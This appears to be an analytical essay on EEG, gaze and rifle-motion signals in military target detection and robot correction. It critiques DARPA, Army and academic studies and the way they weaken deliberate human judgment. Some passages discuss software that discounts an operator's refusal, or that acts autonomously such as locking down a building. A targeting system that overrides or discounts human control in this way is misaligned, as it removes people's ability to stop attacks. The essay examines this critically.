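The quality of the filter is hard to judge from the fall in false alarms from 810 to five, because the announcement does not give the share of targets that the software found by itself. A viewer who can only discard pictures cannot raise that share, but can lower it by discarding real targets. If the software alone found 99 per cent of the targets, the human stage lost eight percentage points of detection, whereas if it found 92 per cent, the human stage lost only one.

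DARPA also did not define a "target event". If each event was one picture, a soldier could have viewed an hour's worth in under four minutes, which would make the job bearable. Military Embedded Systems' *DARPA surveillance system uses EEG for image filtering* (2012) instead reports 810 false positives out of 2,304 events. The other 1,494 could then have been real targets, an oddly high share for a method that works best when targets are rare. The same article compares the 91 per cent with 53 per cent for traditional cameras. The 53 per cent is DARPA's 47 per cent miss rate subtracted from 100, and the agency did not explain whether the older equipment was tested on the same targets and terrain. HRL Laboratories' *HRL in Phase III Development of World's First "Cognitive-Neural" Binocular Threat-Warning System* (2011) reports that an earlier version beat expert binocular users in the field,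 but gives no figures.

The number of operators and the length of their sessions are missing too. Both matter because decoders in the Augmented Cognition programme needed frequent recalibration and worked much better for some people than for others. DARPA's programme manager said the system reduced the operator's load, but this claim also lacks a measurement.

DARPA also did not report how well a soldier would have done by pressing a button. Khosla and colleagues argue that the P300 is far more reliable because it follows the picture after a fixed delay, while the delay before a button press varies. With a typical reaction time of half a second, a press would come about five pictures late, and the software could not identify with certainty which picture had prompted it.

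An Army project allows a rough comparison between button presses and EEG decoding. Ries, Gibson and colleagues (2014), in *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems*, showed 13 people five pictures a second from a video game. About one in 20 pictures contained an armed soldier, and the participants pressed a button when they saw one. They averaged 0.81 on a measure that combines the share of targets found with the share of presses that were correct. The EEG decoder scored 0.875 on a different measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. On that measure, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

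The two scores can't be compared directly, and the method favoured the button. If any of the three pictures before a press contained a target, the researchers credited the press to that picture, which they could do only because they knew where the targets were. The results also count against the claim of a fixed delay. The brain's response came later when people reacted later, and the slowest responses tended to be to targets that were hard to see. A simple alternative would be to let the soldier press a button and then replay the last ten pictures slowly. That would take a few seconds per press and require no cap.

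### Whether a person looked again

Whether the system preserved explicit judgment depends on what happened to a picture after the decoder flagged it. DARPA says the software would "cue images for operator review", but in the steps it describes, this review is the rapid viewing itself, not a separate careful check. Military Embedded Systems reports that the system highlighted pictures for further review after a spike in brain activity, but not who reviewed them or whether the system held the alert until that person answered.

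HRL's patents give less support for a second look. Khosla and colleagues call the EEG score "the final score" and assign the label directly from it, with no later step in which anyone studies the picture. *Cognitive-neural method for image analysis*, an earlier patent on which this work builds, includes an operator's visual inspection as one option for the human stage, with rapid presentation as another. Patents don't necessarily describe how equipment is used in the field, so operators may have taken a second look anyway, but the developers' documents do not establish that the system required one.

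Ries and colleagues included a confirmation step. In their simulator, a vehicle commander searched for an armed person at each road junction, either by steering a camera or by watching a rapid series of pictures. The software then showed the commander the three pictures with the highest brain-response scores to confirm. In a test with 14 people at five pictures a second, the average time to find the target fell from about 38 seconds with the camera to 14 with the pictures. Accuracy was 85 per cent with the pictures and 80 per cent with the camera, which was not a significant difference. In a smaller test at two pictures a second, the method saved no time. The result at five pictures a second suggests that a system can include confirmation and still be faster than a manual search.

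With such a step, the P300 only determines which pictures a person examines first. That person can take time over them, ask for a wider view and reject them all. Without it, the soldier's reaction to a tenth-of-a-second glimpse becomes the label. The soldier has perceived something but has not had time to understand what it is or consider what should follow, and has not authorised anything. This is tolerable if the label only makes a sentry raise his binoculars. It is much less tolerable if the label goes to a mortar crew who assume that somebody has already identified the target, and even less so if the response fires a weapon directly.

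The second look also requires more than the original picture, because HRL's pictures could be as small as 256 by 256 pixels. That is enough to show a man with a rifle but perhaps not a family standing next to him.

An investigator could easily hold the wrong person responsible. A log would show that the picture was in front of the soldier and that the soldier's brain responded, and the investigator might mistake this for a positive identification. But the soldier did not choose to report a target and could not have withheld the response. If nobody checked the picture again, more of the responsibility lies with the engineers who set the threshold and the commander who accepted the labels.

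### What the soldier never sees

A soldier's brain can respond only to pictures that the software selects. Ries and colleagues tried a well-known algorithm that finds the parts of a scene that stand out in contrast, colour or orientation. In their example, it marked many features of a street but missed the armed man. They expected such misses to be common, since military targets are usually camouflaged or partly hidden. They therefore chose the pictures for their comparisons by hand and always included the target. The time saved in their simulator assumes a filter that never misses a target, which no real filter achieves.

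HRL's software did better on its own field data, often with an area under the curve of 0.9 or more. But a good filter fills the series with real targets, and the P300 weakens when targets are common. People also tend to miss a target that comes shortly after another, an effect called the attentional blink. Khosla and colleagues respond by spacing out pictures from neighbouring parts of the scene and by removing the "sure bets", pictures that the software already rates as likely targets, before the soldier sees them.

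In one set of field data, this removed 54.2 per cent of the targets from the series, with a false positive rate of 1.2 per cent. The patent suggests setting the threshold by the rate of false positives that users will accept, which implies that no human checks the software's decision on these pictures. The software would then label more than half of the targets without any human seeing them. A soldier would judge only the pictures in the middle of the range, after the software had dropped the unlikely ones and accepted the likely ones. The patent dates from after the field tests, so the tested kit may have worked differently.

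The benefit to the decoder was modest. Khosla and colleagues tested one volunteer on video chosen for its many targets. The area under the curve rose from 0.60 to 0.64 with better spacing, and to 0.72 when they also removed the sure bets. Sending the sure bets to a person for an unhurried look would make more sense, since they need no brain response to get attention.

### What evokes no response

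If a picture shown to the soldier evokes no P300, it gets a low score and disappears without anyone deciding to drop it. A soldier who looks at a shape in the bushes and concludes that it is a goat has made a judgment that others can question later. But when the decoder finds no response, the soldier may have recognised a goat, blinked or not noticed the shape.

Such misses depend on the type of threat. In *Through A Scanner Quickly*, Trumbo, Matzen and colleagues showed 12 airport security officers X-ray images of luggage at ten a second. Each burst of 50 images contained at most one threat, and the officers then pressed a button to say whether they had seen one. The US screening agency rated all the bags as easy, yet only weapons with a typical appearance evoked a clear P300. For types of weapon whose appearance varies, the researchers could detect no P300, even after averaging over many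 bursts.

The button answers were not much better. Viewing bags from above, the officers reported a threat in 98 per cent of bursts with a typical weapon, 39 per cent with an untypical one and 25 per cent with no weapon. Untypical weapons therefore raised the rate by only 14 percentage points. The main problem seems to be the speed of the pictures, and replacing the EEG with a button would not solve it.

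Ries and colleagues found the same pattern with armed soldiers. Small, distant or half-hidden figures produced lower brain scores than obvious ones, so the decoder is most likely to miss people who are trying hardest to hide. Doing a second task at the same time can make detection worse. When people watched two rapid series at once, the area under the curve fell from 0.80 to 0.69. When they did an easy map task while watching one series, their brain scores didn't change, but they made more mistakes on the map.

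The patent *Rapid Serial Visual Presentation Triage Prioritization Based on User State Assessment* (2013) describes a partial remedy, a system that also monitors the viewer's state. If a picture evokes no response while the viewer is alert, the system gives it low priority. If the viewer was inattentive or tired, the system treats the picture as unknown and has it examined again. This is better than taking every missing response to mean there is no target, but it relies on workload sensing, with all its problems, and would not have helped the airport officers, who may have been fully alert. Having someone regularly study a random sample of the dropped pictures would at least show how many targets were being missed.

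Operators' misses may also affect later sessions. In the earlier HRL patent, the software adapts itself to the results of the brain analysis, and Northrop Grumman likewise planned to train its algorithms on soldiers' responses to the presence or absence of threats. If nobody noticed a hidden fighter, the software could then treat that fighter as an example of what to ignore. Army researchers later tried to collect such training labels during soldiers' ordinary duty.

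### A 2025 system that consults the brain when the machine is uncertain

Newer work gives the human a smaller role. *Neuroanatomy-Informed Brain–Machine Hybrid Intelligence for Robust Acoustic Target Detection* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone-detection system built at the Beijing Institute of Technology. An acoustic detector processes the same sound that a person hears through headphones. The system normally uses the detector's answer and uses the person's EEG only when the detector's confidence is low.

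The EEG decoder, Tri-SDANet, is a neural network that divides 60 electrodes into three equal groups, over the sides, front and back of the head. It analyses each group over a different length of time because the hearing areas at the sides react first, about 150 milliseconds after a drone becomes audible, and other regions follow. In a first experiment with eight people, the decoder classified 87.5 per cent of the recordings correctly.

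Eight people then listened to five-minute recordings of strong wind and voices, each with 12 drone sounds. Half of the drone sounds came from drone types that were absent from the training data for both the decoder and the detector.

| Method | Drones detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic detector alone | 94.17% of familiar types, 40% of new types when faint | 0.76% |
| EEG alone | 84.20% | 10.74% |
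| Detector, with EEG when unsure | 88.84% | 2.5% |

The EEG worked about equally well for familiar and new drones, which is the best argument for keeping a listener. Combining the EEG with the detector found more drones than the EEG alone, with under a quarter of the false alarms, but produced more than three times as many false alarms as the detector alone. A false alarm rate of 2.5 per cent means about 90 false alarms in an hour without drones, if the rate applies to each one-second decision.

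The results may also overstate how well the system handles new drones. Shi and colleagues used sounds from all six drone types, including the three new ones, to set how unsure the detector must be before the system uses the EEG. The test recordings were different, but this setting had already been tuned to those types.

The detector estimates the probability that a sound is only background noise, and the system uses the listener's EEG only when this estimate is between 0.5 and 0.718. In this range "no drone" is the more likely answer, but not by a wide margin, and the listener's brain response can change it to an alarm. This suits a system designed to miss fewer drones, but because the system ignores the EEG when the detector rates a drone as more likely, the listener cannot veto a false alarm.

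The person also has to listen all the time, even though the system uses the EEG only some of the time, because the brain response must already exist when the detector becomes unsure. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could affect performance, and they suggest choosing the best listener for the job. With their best participant listening, the system detected 89.08 per cent of drones with a false alarm rate of 0.85 per cent.

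As in HRL's patent, the selected answer is the final result, and no one hears the sound again before the system reports a drone. That is acceptable when the warning only sends someone to look at the sky. If the alarm triggered a jammer or a gun, the system would need a person who could replay the sound, check other sensors and stop the response, especially when the detector reported high confidence.

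## Learning targets from soldiers' gaze: the Army's opportunistic sensing

DARPA's threat warning system required a soldier to wear an EEG cap and watch a stream of pictures. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory want to collect similar information from soldiers who are busy doing something else, an approach they call opportunistic sensing. They record where a soldier looks, how the soldier's brain responds and where the rifle points, then turn these implicit signals into labels for training target-recognition software.

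*Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing* (Lance, Larkin and colleagues, 2020) argues for collecting data from tasks that soldiers already perform, without adding tasks or making them worse at their jobs. Target-recognition software learns from labelled examples, but very few labelled images from real operations exist. The software can also fail when conditions or enemy tactics change, so it needs new labels continually. Asking soldiers to label images in combat could distract them at a disastrous moment.

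That is a good reason not to interrupt a soldier, but it makes labels harder to check. Asking the soldier whose glance produced a label to confirm it would add a task, so any check has to come later or from someone else.

### From a glance to a search

The laboratory's main project on gaze is Tactical Awareness via Collective Knowledge, or TACK. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers train tech tools based on Soldier sensory data* (2021) describes software that records what a person looked at and when, along with pupil size and heart and brain activity. The researchers also used EEG to build what they call a human-interest detector.

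Jonathan Touryan, who leads TACK, explained the idea to Fox News using the example of a squad looking for enemy Humvees. As the soldiers move, sensors attached to their glasses pick up what catches their attention. The software combines the responses of soldiers who see the same object from different angles and maps the object. It then detects that the group is "very interested in humvees and vehicles" and searches the rest of the area for more, so that the soldiers are not surprised by one around the next corner.

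The first step is to work out what a soldier looked at. Enders, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of elevated situational awareness for active duty soldiers*, give an exact rule for doing this in a virtual landscape. Their eye tracker took 300 readings a second, and they counted any pause longer than 100 milliseconds as a fixation. For each reading, the software drew a line from the viewer into the scene and recorded what it hit. The object with the most hits became the "fixated object" if it received at least 10 per cent of the readings.

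Under this rule, if 25 per cent of the readings hit one object, 10 per cent hit another and 65 per cent hit the ground or sky, the software records a look at the first object. This makes sense for a vehicle half hidden by bushes, but it also means that someone who mainly looked at the ground can contribute a label. In a virtual landscape, the software has a record of what every object is and where it stands, but outdoors it would have to find the object in a camera image, which is hardest for the unfamiliar objects that most need labels.

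The next step is to estimate whether the soldier was looking at something of interest. Studies reviewed in *EEG and Eye Tracking Signatures of Target Encoding during Structured Visual Search* found that people usually look longer at things they are searching for, and that their pupils widen more. A P300 adds evidence that something drew the person's attention.

Touryan said the benefit was that the soldiers had given him the information "without them having to radio back". This could save time, and a soldier under fire may have no chance to speak. But in a radio report, a soldier can also add a judgment, such as that the vehicle is probably a farmer's, that the view was poor, or that nobody should shoot yet. A soldier can also decide not to report something, and the sensors remove that choice.

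According to C4ISRNET, a soldier's look could send a companion drone to inspect the spot. The Fox News article goes further and suggests that pooled responses could help call in air support or direct ground fire at a specific target. That is a journalist's scenario, not a documented function of TACK, but it shows how few steps there could be between a soldier's glance and a strike.

### Experiments with gaze and EEG

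Enders and colleagues asked 21 active-duty service members and 15 civilians to count Humvees while moving through a virtual canyon with a keyboard and mouse. The canyon contained 15 Humvees and about 166 other objects, such as aircraft, furniture and barrels. Partway through, the participants also had to add up numbers they heard. The service members reported a median of 15 Humvees and the civilians 14. In both groups, the counts from the eye tracker did not differ significantly from the counts people reported.

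This is good evidence that gaze can reveal which known objects a person has noticed. It is weaker evidence for opportunistic labelling, because the researchers compared two groups of people and did not train target-recognition software on the participants' gaze. In addition, all the Humvees were the same model, and the participants knew what to look for.

Service members' brain responses were more concentrated in their first looks at an object than civilians' were, so software that averaged over all looks might underrate their interest. During the arithmetic, civilians spent less time looking at each object but service members did not, so dwell time depends on who is looking and what else they are doing. The researchers also dropped seven participants from the gaze analysis because of poor eye-tracking data, even though everyone was sitting at a desk.

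In another experiment, the laboratory and the defence contractor DCS Corporation tested whether the P300 brain response could direct computer vision software to the things a human would pick out. AFCEA's *For Combat-Ready Robots, Add a Dash of Humanity* describes soldiers in EEG caps travelling through a simulated city. They looked for threats, such as an armed man or an overturned table that could hide a bomb, and for harmless counterparts, such as an unarmed person or a table they could see under. Including the harmless counterparts was a sound choice, because the P300 is particularly unreliable with them. The article gives no accuracy figures.

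### The rifle as a pointer

A rifle's movements are easier to record than brain activity. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Andrew Tweedell of the Army Research Laboratory describes how his team fitted a rifle with motion sensors and a camera and classified its movements using categories from eye-tracking research. Holding the aim on a stationary target corresponds to a fixation, following a moving target to the eye's smooth pursuit, and switching between targets to a jump of the eyes.

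Soldiers performed these movements at a live-fire range, and a classifier sorted the sensor readings into six categories: raising the weapon, steady aiming, switching targets, tracking, firing and none of these. It was 95 per cent accurate and could work in real time. The slides do not give the number of soldiers or the accuracy for each category, so one common, easily recognised category could account for much of the score.

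The labels are useful immediately. For example, when the recognition software loses a target, the rifle's motion can help it keep a marker in the right place. Tweedell's team also collected data in mock battles, where a soldier's behaviour could indicate which moments of video were worth keeping. According to the slides, this reduces about 30,000 frames to 3,000, which would save a lot of manual work.

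Aiming is better evidence of a threat than looking, since soldiers learn not to point a weapon at something without reason. But a soldier may use the rifle's sight to check whether a distant person is armed. The 95 per cent figure measures how well software recognises what the rifle is doing, not why. A shot is a fairly trustworthy label in a mock battle, where everyone knows who is playing the enemy, but in a real village the software could record a careful check on a civilian as steady aim at a target.

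The same slides describe research on an aim-assisting trigger whose release activates only when the aim point is within a set area of the target. If a weapon like this used recognition software trained on opportunistic labels, earlier soldiers' aiming could affect when a later soldier's rifle fires. The later soldier would still decide to shoot, but a wrong label could place the permitted area on the wrong person or hold back a justified shot.

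### What became of the programme

TACK seems to have remained a research tool. C4ISRNET reported around 2021 that developers hoped that by 2025 it would help commanders by assessing how well squads understood their surroundings, and that they had further goals for 2035 to 2050. But the public code in Army Research Laboratory's *Tactical Awareness via Collective Knowledge* is a set of add-ons for a video-game engine that record what players do and what happens in the game. DCS Corporation (2024) likewise describes TACK as a simulation environment for developing models of human perception, which can then inform opportunistic sensing.

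There is no clear public sign that the Army fielded the method in 2025 or 2026, but it is still interested in target recognition. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, reports on work to put target recognition software on small drones so that squads can find targets faster. Such software still needs labelled examples, so there is still a reason to collect them from soldiers at work.

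### From "looked at" to "hostile"

To label an object as a target from a soldier's glance, the software must infer that the object was relevant to the soldier, and then that it was relevant because it was hostile.

Gaze and EEG give some support to the first inference. In The National Interest's *The U.S. Army Wants to Merge AI and the Human Brain*, Touryan said his team wanted to know whether it could measure or infer which objects were relevant to a soldier's task. But people also look at bright colours, sudden movements and things they might trip over. In the virtual canyon, participants looked at trail markers because they needed them to find their way.

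The second inference is much weaker. A soldier may watch a school closely to keep fire away from it, or watch a child who might run into the road. Even the Humvee is an awkward example, because American soldiers use Humvees and have good reason to look for friendly ones. Treating attention as a sign of hostility could therefore produce the worst labels when soldiers are most careful about civilians.

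An earlier experiment at the laboratory, reported by Marathe, Ries and colleagues (2015) in *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance*, measured part of this problem. The researchers showed people two pictures a second of a simulated desert city and analysed data from 17 participants. The targets were pictures of a person with a weapon. When all the other pictures were empty street scenes, the EEG decoder misclassified fewer than 10 per cent of each kind. The researchers then added pictures of unarmed people, which were as rare as the armed ones. Although the decoder had been trained to reject these, it classified about 39 per cent of them as targets.

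Suppose that soldiers look at 100 people, 10 of them armed, and the decoder detects nine of the armed people. If it also mislabels 35 of the 90 unarmed people (39 per cent) as targets, about four in five of the people it labels as targets are unarmed. The experiment did not test a decoder on patrol, and newer decoders may do better, but unarmed people far outnumber armed people in most towns.

Using only the decoder's most confident answers cut errors on armed people and empty streets almost to zero, but errors on unarmed people stayed high. Marathe and colleagues calculated that a person would have to label about 30 per cent of the pictures by hand to bring the error rate for unarmed people down to 20 per cent. At one second per picture, this would add 60 per cent to the total time, and the calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake.

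The timing of the brain response suggests a reason. Responses to armed and unarmed people were similar from about 200 to 400 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and differed mainly between 400 and 600 milliseconds. Participants also took about 88 milliseconds longer to press a button for an armed person when unarmed people were among the pictures. Fox News reports that Army scientists hoped to capture a signal "before the brain can cognitively do something", but a system that acts that early would be using the part of the response that differs least between fighters and bystanders.

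If the software pooled three soldiers' responses and each soldier had an independent 39 per cent chance of triggering a false label, all three would do so about 6 per cent of the time. But if a man starts running and all three turn to look, their responses are not independent, and their agreement adds very little. The researchers defined a target as someone who is armed, so even a perfect decoder of this kind would detect only that, and a guard, a police officer or an ally may also carry a weapon.

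### When a glance contributes to a strike

Suppose four soldiers on patrol look at a white pickup because a child has just run out from behind it. The software labels the pickup as an object of interest and adds it to the training data. A day later, a drone finds a similar pickup several kilometres away. An officer sees the match on a screen, with a note that four soldiers identified this type of vehicle, and approves a strike. The soldiers did not propose the strike and may not know they contributed to it.

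The obvious reply is that a person still authorised the strike. Vernon Lawhern, a mathematical statistician at the laboratory, told AFCEA that a human in the loop is a way to control AI when the consequences could be catastrophic. There is also some evidence that involving a person need not be slow. After a trial of aided threat recognition, an official quoted by Breaking Defense said that "having that person in the loop is not a huge time sink". The system had sent the person only the most important findings instead of all the video, which he said sped up the mission.

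The reply is good if the officer examines the second pickup afresh, can ask for more information and knows where the label came from, but not if the officer mistakes four glances for four identifications. The officer may also count the same evidence twice, because the soldiers' interest and the software's match look like separate reasons to attack even though the soldiers' interest helped produce the match. If the system forwards only what it classifies as important, the officer may never see the child.

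Lawhern also suggested that AI might act without human intervention when the consequences are low. A label has almost no consequences when the software creates it, but may have grave ones once it affects a strike. After retraining, the label's influence is spread across the software's internal settings, so deleting the original database entry no longer undoes it. Legal liability is a separate question, but the soldiers did not decide to attack.

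The designers could prevent much of this by recording "looked at for two seconds" instead of "threat" and having people review the labels after a mission, before any software learns from them. This would be slower but would keep the main advantage, that nobody has to label images during a fight.

### When the software discounts the human

The reply that a person authorises the strike also assumes that this person's decision is final. *The Privileged Sensing Framework* (2018), from another project led by the laboratory, challenges that assumption. It proposes that a joint system should give each human or machine more or less influence depending on its abilities, the task and the goal, because people get tired and distracted, and even skilled people sometimes make serious mistakes.

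R&D World's *New Study Challenges Long-Accepted Views on Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2017) gives the laboratory's own account. It describes the human as "a special class of sensor" and no longer as the "ultimate and absolute command arbiter", but also says that the framework preserves the human as a central authority. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a central authority should be able to overrule the system, not just provide input that a commander can overrule.

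A related project in Marathe, Files and colleagues (2017), in *Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)*, estimated how reliable a person was and gave decisions from unreliable periods less influence on the joint result. The project used more elaborate rules, but a weighted average illustrates the effect:

combined estimate = w × human estimate + (1 − w) × machine estimate

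Suppose an operator puts the chance that a vehicle is hostile at 10 per cent, the software puts it at 80 per cent, and the system flags anything above 50 per cent. With equal weights, the combined estimate is 45 per cent and the system does not flag the vehicle. If the system classifies the operator as tired and reduces w, the weight on the operator's estimate, to 0.25, the combined estimate rises to 62.5 per cent and the system flags the vehicle, even though neither the operator's opinion nor the evidence has changed.

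Weighting can also favour the human. In one HIVE experiment, 21 people without special training did better than the comparison software at judging whether two video clips from a robot showed the same place. A system that took this into account would rely on them more. Ignoring fatigue is also dangerous, since an exhausted operator may overlook an attack on friendly troops.

But the method depends on estimating reliability accurately, and the HIVE report concedes that existing ways of sensing people produce inconsistent or invalid data in real-world conditions. In a test with 17 people, a stronger alpha rhythm went with better target detection in some participants and worse in others. Applying one rule based on that rhythm to everyone would therefore discount some people when they were performing at their best. The evidence for the Privileged Sensing Framework comes from simulations, although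 the laboratory says later studies extended the approach to driving, target detection, and command and control.

Secrecy would make a wrong estimate more dangerous. Most of the mission commanders Jei and colleagues tested did not notice the cues that guided their attention, but their decisions still took effect. If a system secretly discounts an operator's input, a correct decision may have no effect. An operator who believes their "no" has stopped an attack has no reason to repeat it, call a superior or look for another way to intervene.

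AFCEA reports a plan that goes beyond discounting. Jean Vettel of the laboratory described a future AI that locks down a building by itself when it detects a terrorist inside and stress in the soldier it works with. A lockdown can usually be reversed, so acting quickly may be worth the risk. For an attack, a safer rule would be that a low estimate of the operator's reliability can delay the weapon or bring in a second person, but can never reduce the weight given to the operator's refusal. The operator should also be able to see the estimate and challenge it.

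## Correcting a machine from the brain's error response

Refusing an attack normally takes a word or a key press. An error-related potential, which the brain produces when a person sees a machine do something that seems wrong, might convey an objection without either. Some of its first uses were to correct mistakes by brain-computer interfaces. In one test that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe, two people moved a cursor by imagining movements, and the software misread about 30 per cent of their commands. Undoing a step after each detected error response cut the error rate to less than 9 per cent. Decoders of the response still worked as well several months after calibration, whereas Boeing's engineers thought they might have to retrain their workload decoder every few hours.

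### Redirecting a robot's arm

In 2017 a team from MIT and Boston University tried the same idea on a physical robot. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues seated each volunteer half a metre from Baxter, an industrial robot, and recorded EEG from 48 electrodes. One of two lights showed the volunteer which of two objects was correct. Baxter picked an object at random and first moved its arm sideways towards it. In the sessions where the EEG controlled the robot, this pick had a 70 per cent chance of being correct.

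The volunteer only had to watch Baxter and judge its choice. A switch under the robot's arm marked the instant the arm lifted. The software collected 800 milliseconds of EEG from that instant, kept the data from the nine electrodes over the centre of the head, and took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to classify the signal. If it detected an error response, Baxter reached for the other object; otherwise, the robot carried on.

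Twelve people took part, and only one had used an EEG system before. Seven watched the robot without influencing it, and five controlled it. The researchers excluded one of the five, who had been meditating, so the results for real-time correction come from four people. Each of them first completed 50 trials to train the decoder.

When the researchers later reanalysed these sessions using all the data, the decoder was right in 64.2 per cent of trials, against 56.5 per cent by chance. It did worse in real time because it had fewer trials to learn from. With only two objects, the robot ended up with the right one exactly when the decoder was right. Even at 64 per cent, the robot would have done better without correction, because its own random choices were right 70 per cent of the time. The experiment showed that a brain response can redirect a robot within a second, but not that this improves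 the robot's choices.

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues hoped that people could one day tell a factory robot to stop instantly, without pressing a button. But their decoder took slightly over 800 milliseconds, longer than a typical button press, which takes about half a second. The method's main advantage is that the person does not have to decide to act. That could help someone whose hands are full, but it is a drawback in an attack, which calls for a decision.

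The volunteers' brains responded again when the robot acted against their judgment, for instance by abandoning the right object after a false alarm. This second response was about twice as large as the first. In later analysis, the decoder classified it with 86.5 per cent accuracy in trials where the robot's first choice had been right. The researchers suggest using it to make the robot change course again. For sorting objects, this is a sensible way to recover from a false alarm. On a weapon, one involuntary response could halt an attack and a second, triggered by the halt, could restart it, so a signal meant to stop the weapon would also authorise it to fire.

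### A brain signal to stop and a gesture to choose

The next version separated noticing a mistake from choosing what to do about it. In *Plug-and-Play Supervisory Control Using Muscle and Brain Signals* (2018), DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had Baxter move a power drill to one of three points on a mock aircraft fuselage. An error response could only stop the robot. The user then moved through the three targets by flicking the right hand left or right, a gesture detected by electrodes on the forearm. Users could also interrupt with a gesture at any time, regardless of the EEG.

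Seven people tried the system, in about 156 trials each. The robot's first choice was right in 69.5 per cent of trials and its final choice in 97.3 per cent. Muscle signals may account for most of the improvement. The researchers had trained the EEG decoder on three other people so that new users needed no calibration. Its two neural networks had areas under the curve of only about 0.7. The gesture decoder missed about a third of left gestures and 15 per cent of right ones, but users could repeat them. It falsely detected only 17 gestures in five hours.

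No group used gestures alone, so the experiment can't show how much the EEG contributed. The EEG does not seem to have saved time, since corrections that began with an EEG stop added an average of 8.2 seconds to a trial, compared with 5.6 seconds for those the user began with a gesture. The two kinds of trial may have differed in other ways, such as how far the user had to move the selection.

This arrangement is still far better for human control than the first one. The involuntary signal could only halt the machine, and the user picked the target with a deliberate movement. The robot treated the selection as final and resumed once 3.5 seconds had passed without another gesture, which would need to change on a weapon.

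### Training a machine on error responses

The same response can also shape what a machine learns. In reinforcement learning, software tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Designers usually have to write the reward by hand, which is difficult for preferences such as how much room a robot arm should leave around a glass. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, took part of the reward from EEG instead:

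brain reward = 1 − p

Here p is the decoder's estimated probability that the observer's brain produced an error response. Kim combined the brain reward with rewards and penalties for events such as success and collisions to train a simulated arm to move a can past four obstacles. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. Without the brain reward it never succeeded, and with a detailed hand-written reward it succeeded in 54 per cent.

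The decoder was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most people. Its errors matter less in training than in a single correction, because training ran for 150,000 steps and each reading had little effect. But Kim replayed the EEG of 12 people who had watched a different robot, not this arm. The result therefore shows that software can learn from a signal this noisy, but not that the arm learned what those people wanted.

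A follow-up examined how much weight the brain signal should have. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings and this formula:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

When the weight α was 0.3, the arm succeeded in 37 per cent of attempts, compared with 22 per cent without the brain signal. At 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions, but its success rate fell to 14 per cent. Kim and colleagues think that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious. The best weight is uncertain because results varied more between runs than between weights. In Kim's thesis, which used a slightly different formula, the best results came at 0.7, the highest weight tested.

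A designer can also give the decoder's estimate to an agent that has finished training, as an input alongside its camera images. The agent might then brake, ask the operator or carry on, depending on what it learned to do with such a signal. Unlike a reward, which changes how the machine behaves later, possibly when nobody is watching, this input affects only the action under way.

*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) replaces the observer with a model that predicts a person's EEG response from images of a driving scene, and uses the prediction as part of the reward. The method therefore needs no live EEG and does not have to wait for an error response, which comes only after the error. But the car learns from an estimate of how people would react, with no person watching who could correct it. That may be good enough for a car that brakes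 too late, but a weapon trained this way could apply the reactions of a few volunteers to attacks that none of them had seen.

The German government's cybersecurity research agency, Cyberagentur, is funding work in this area. Its *Secure Society* describes a 48-month, 29.85-million-euro project to build autonomous systems that adapt to people's mental states without their active input. The contractor is Zander Laboratories, a start-up co-founded by Laurens Krol, one of the researchers behind the cursor experiment. According to NAT26 (2026), the programme of a conference on neuroadaptive technology, what appears to be the same project has finished its first phase, which covered data collection, decoders that need no calibration, and mobile hardware. The agency plans four demonstrators for safety-critical applications.

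### When the machine is usually right

Baxter chose wrongly in about three trials out of ten, and no armed force would knowingly field a machine that erred so often. Suppose instead that a machine performs 1,000 actions and gets only 10 wrong. The detector flags 80 per cent of the wrong actions (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm for 80 per cent of the right ones (its specificity).

| | Detector stops the machine | Detector stays quiet | Total |
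|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Right actions | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

The detector catches eight of the ten errors and misses two. It also stops 198 right actions, so only 8 of its 206 alarms, about 4 per cent, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, there could be only eight false ones:

required specificity = 1 − 8 ÷ 990 ≈ 99.2%

This assumes that sensitivity stays at 80 per cent, which it would not if the designer only moved the decision threshold. The robot experiments fell far short of these figures, even though the volunteers were calm, knew the right answer and had no other task.

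### Surprise and disapproval

Even a perfect detector would not establish what the response means. Errors in everyday tasks are usually unexpected, so a response to surprise looks the same as a response to error. German researchers separated the two with a shell game in which a volunteer watches a player guess which of two shells hides a ball. In some rounds, the volunteer sees the ball change shells but the player does not, so the volunteer expects the player to guess wrong. *Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* (Albrecht and Bellebaum, 2020) reports that an earlier experiment found a larger response when the tricked player guessed right than when he guessed wrong.

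Another possible explanation was that the volunteers were sharing the tricked player's error, because from his point of view the right shell was a mistake. To test this, Albrecht and Bellebaum moved the shells faster in half of the rounds, which made the player's choice harder to predict without changing what counted as a mistake. Among 33 volunteers, the response changed with the speed, which favours surprise. However, the effect appeared about 160 milliseconds after the choice, much earlier than predicted, and it ran in the opposite direction in the fast rounds.

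Other work also suggests that the response reflects how surprising an action was, not whether it was better or worse than expected. *Slip or fallacy?*, a study of pianists, cites evidence that when people watch others act, expectation may explain all of the apparent effect of whether the action was right or wrong. In *Sharing errors with human and non-human agents*, brain scans showed that a common network was active after observed errors in every condition, which the researchers interpret as a general signal of violated expectations.

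However, Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that the brain's error response depends on an error's meaning as well as its rarity. Albrecht and Bellebaum cite a virtual-reality study in which mistakes in everyday actions evoked stronger responses even when they outnumbered correct actions. They suggest that people may keep expecting someone to manage a simple action. An error can therefore be common but still unexpected, and responding to an error because it is rare or unexpected is not the same as disapproving of it.

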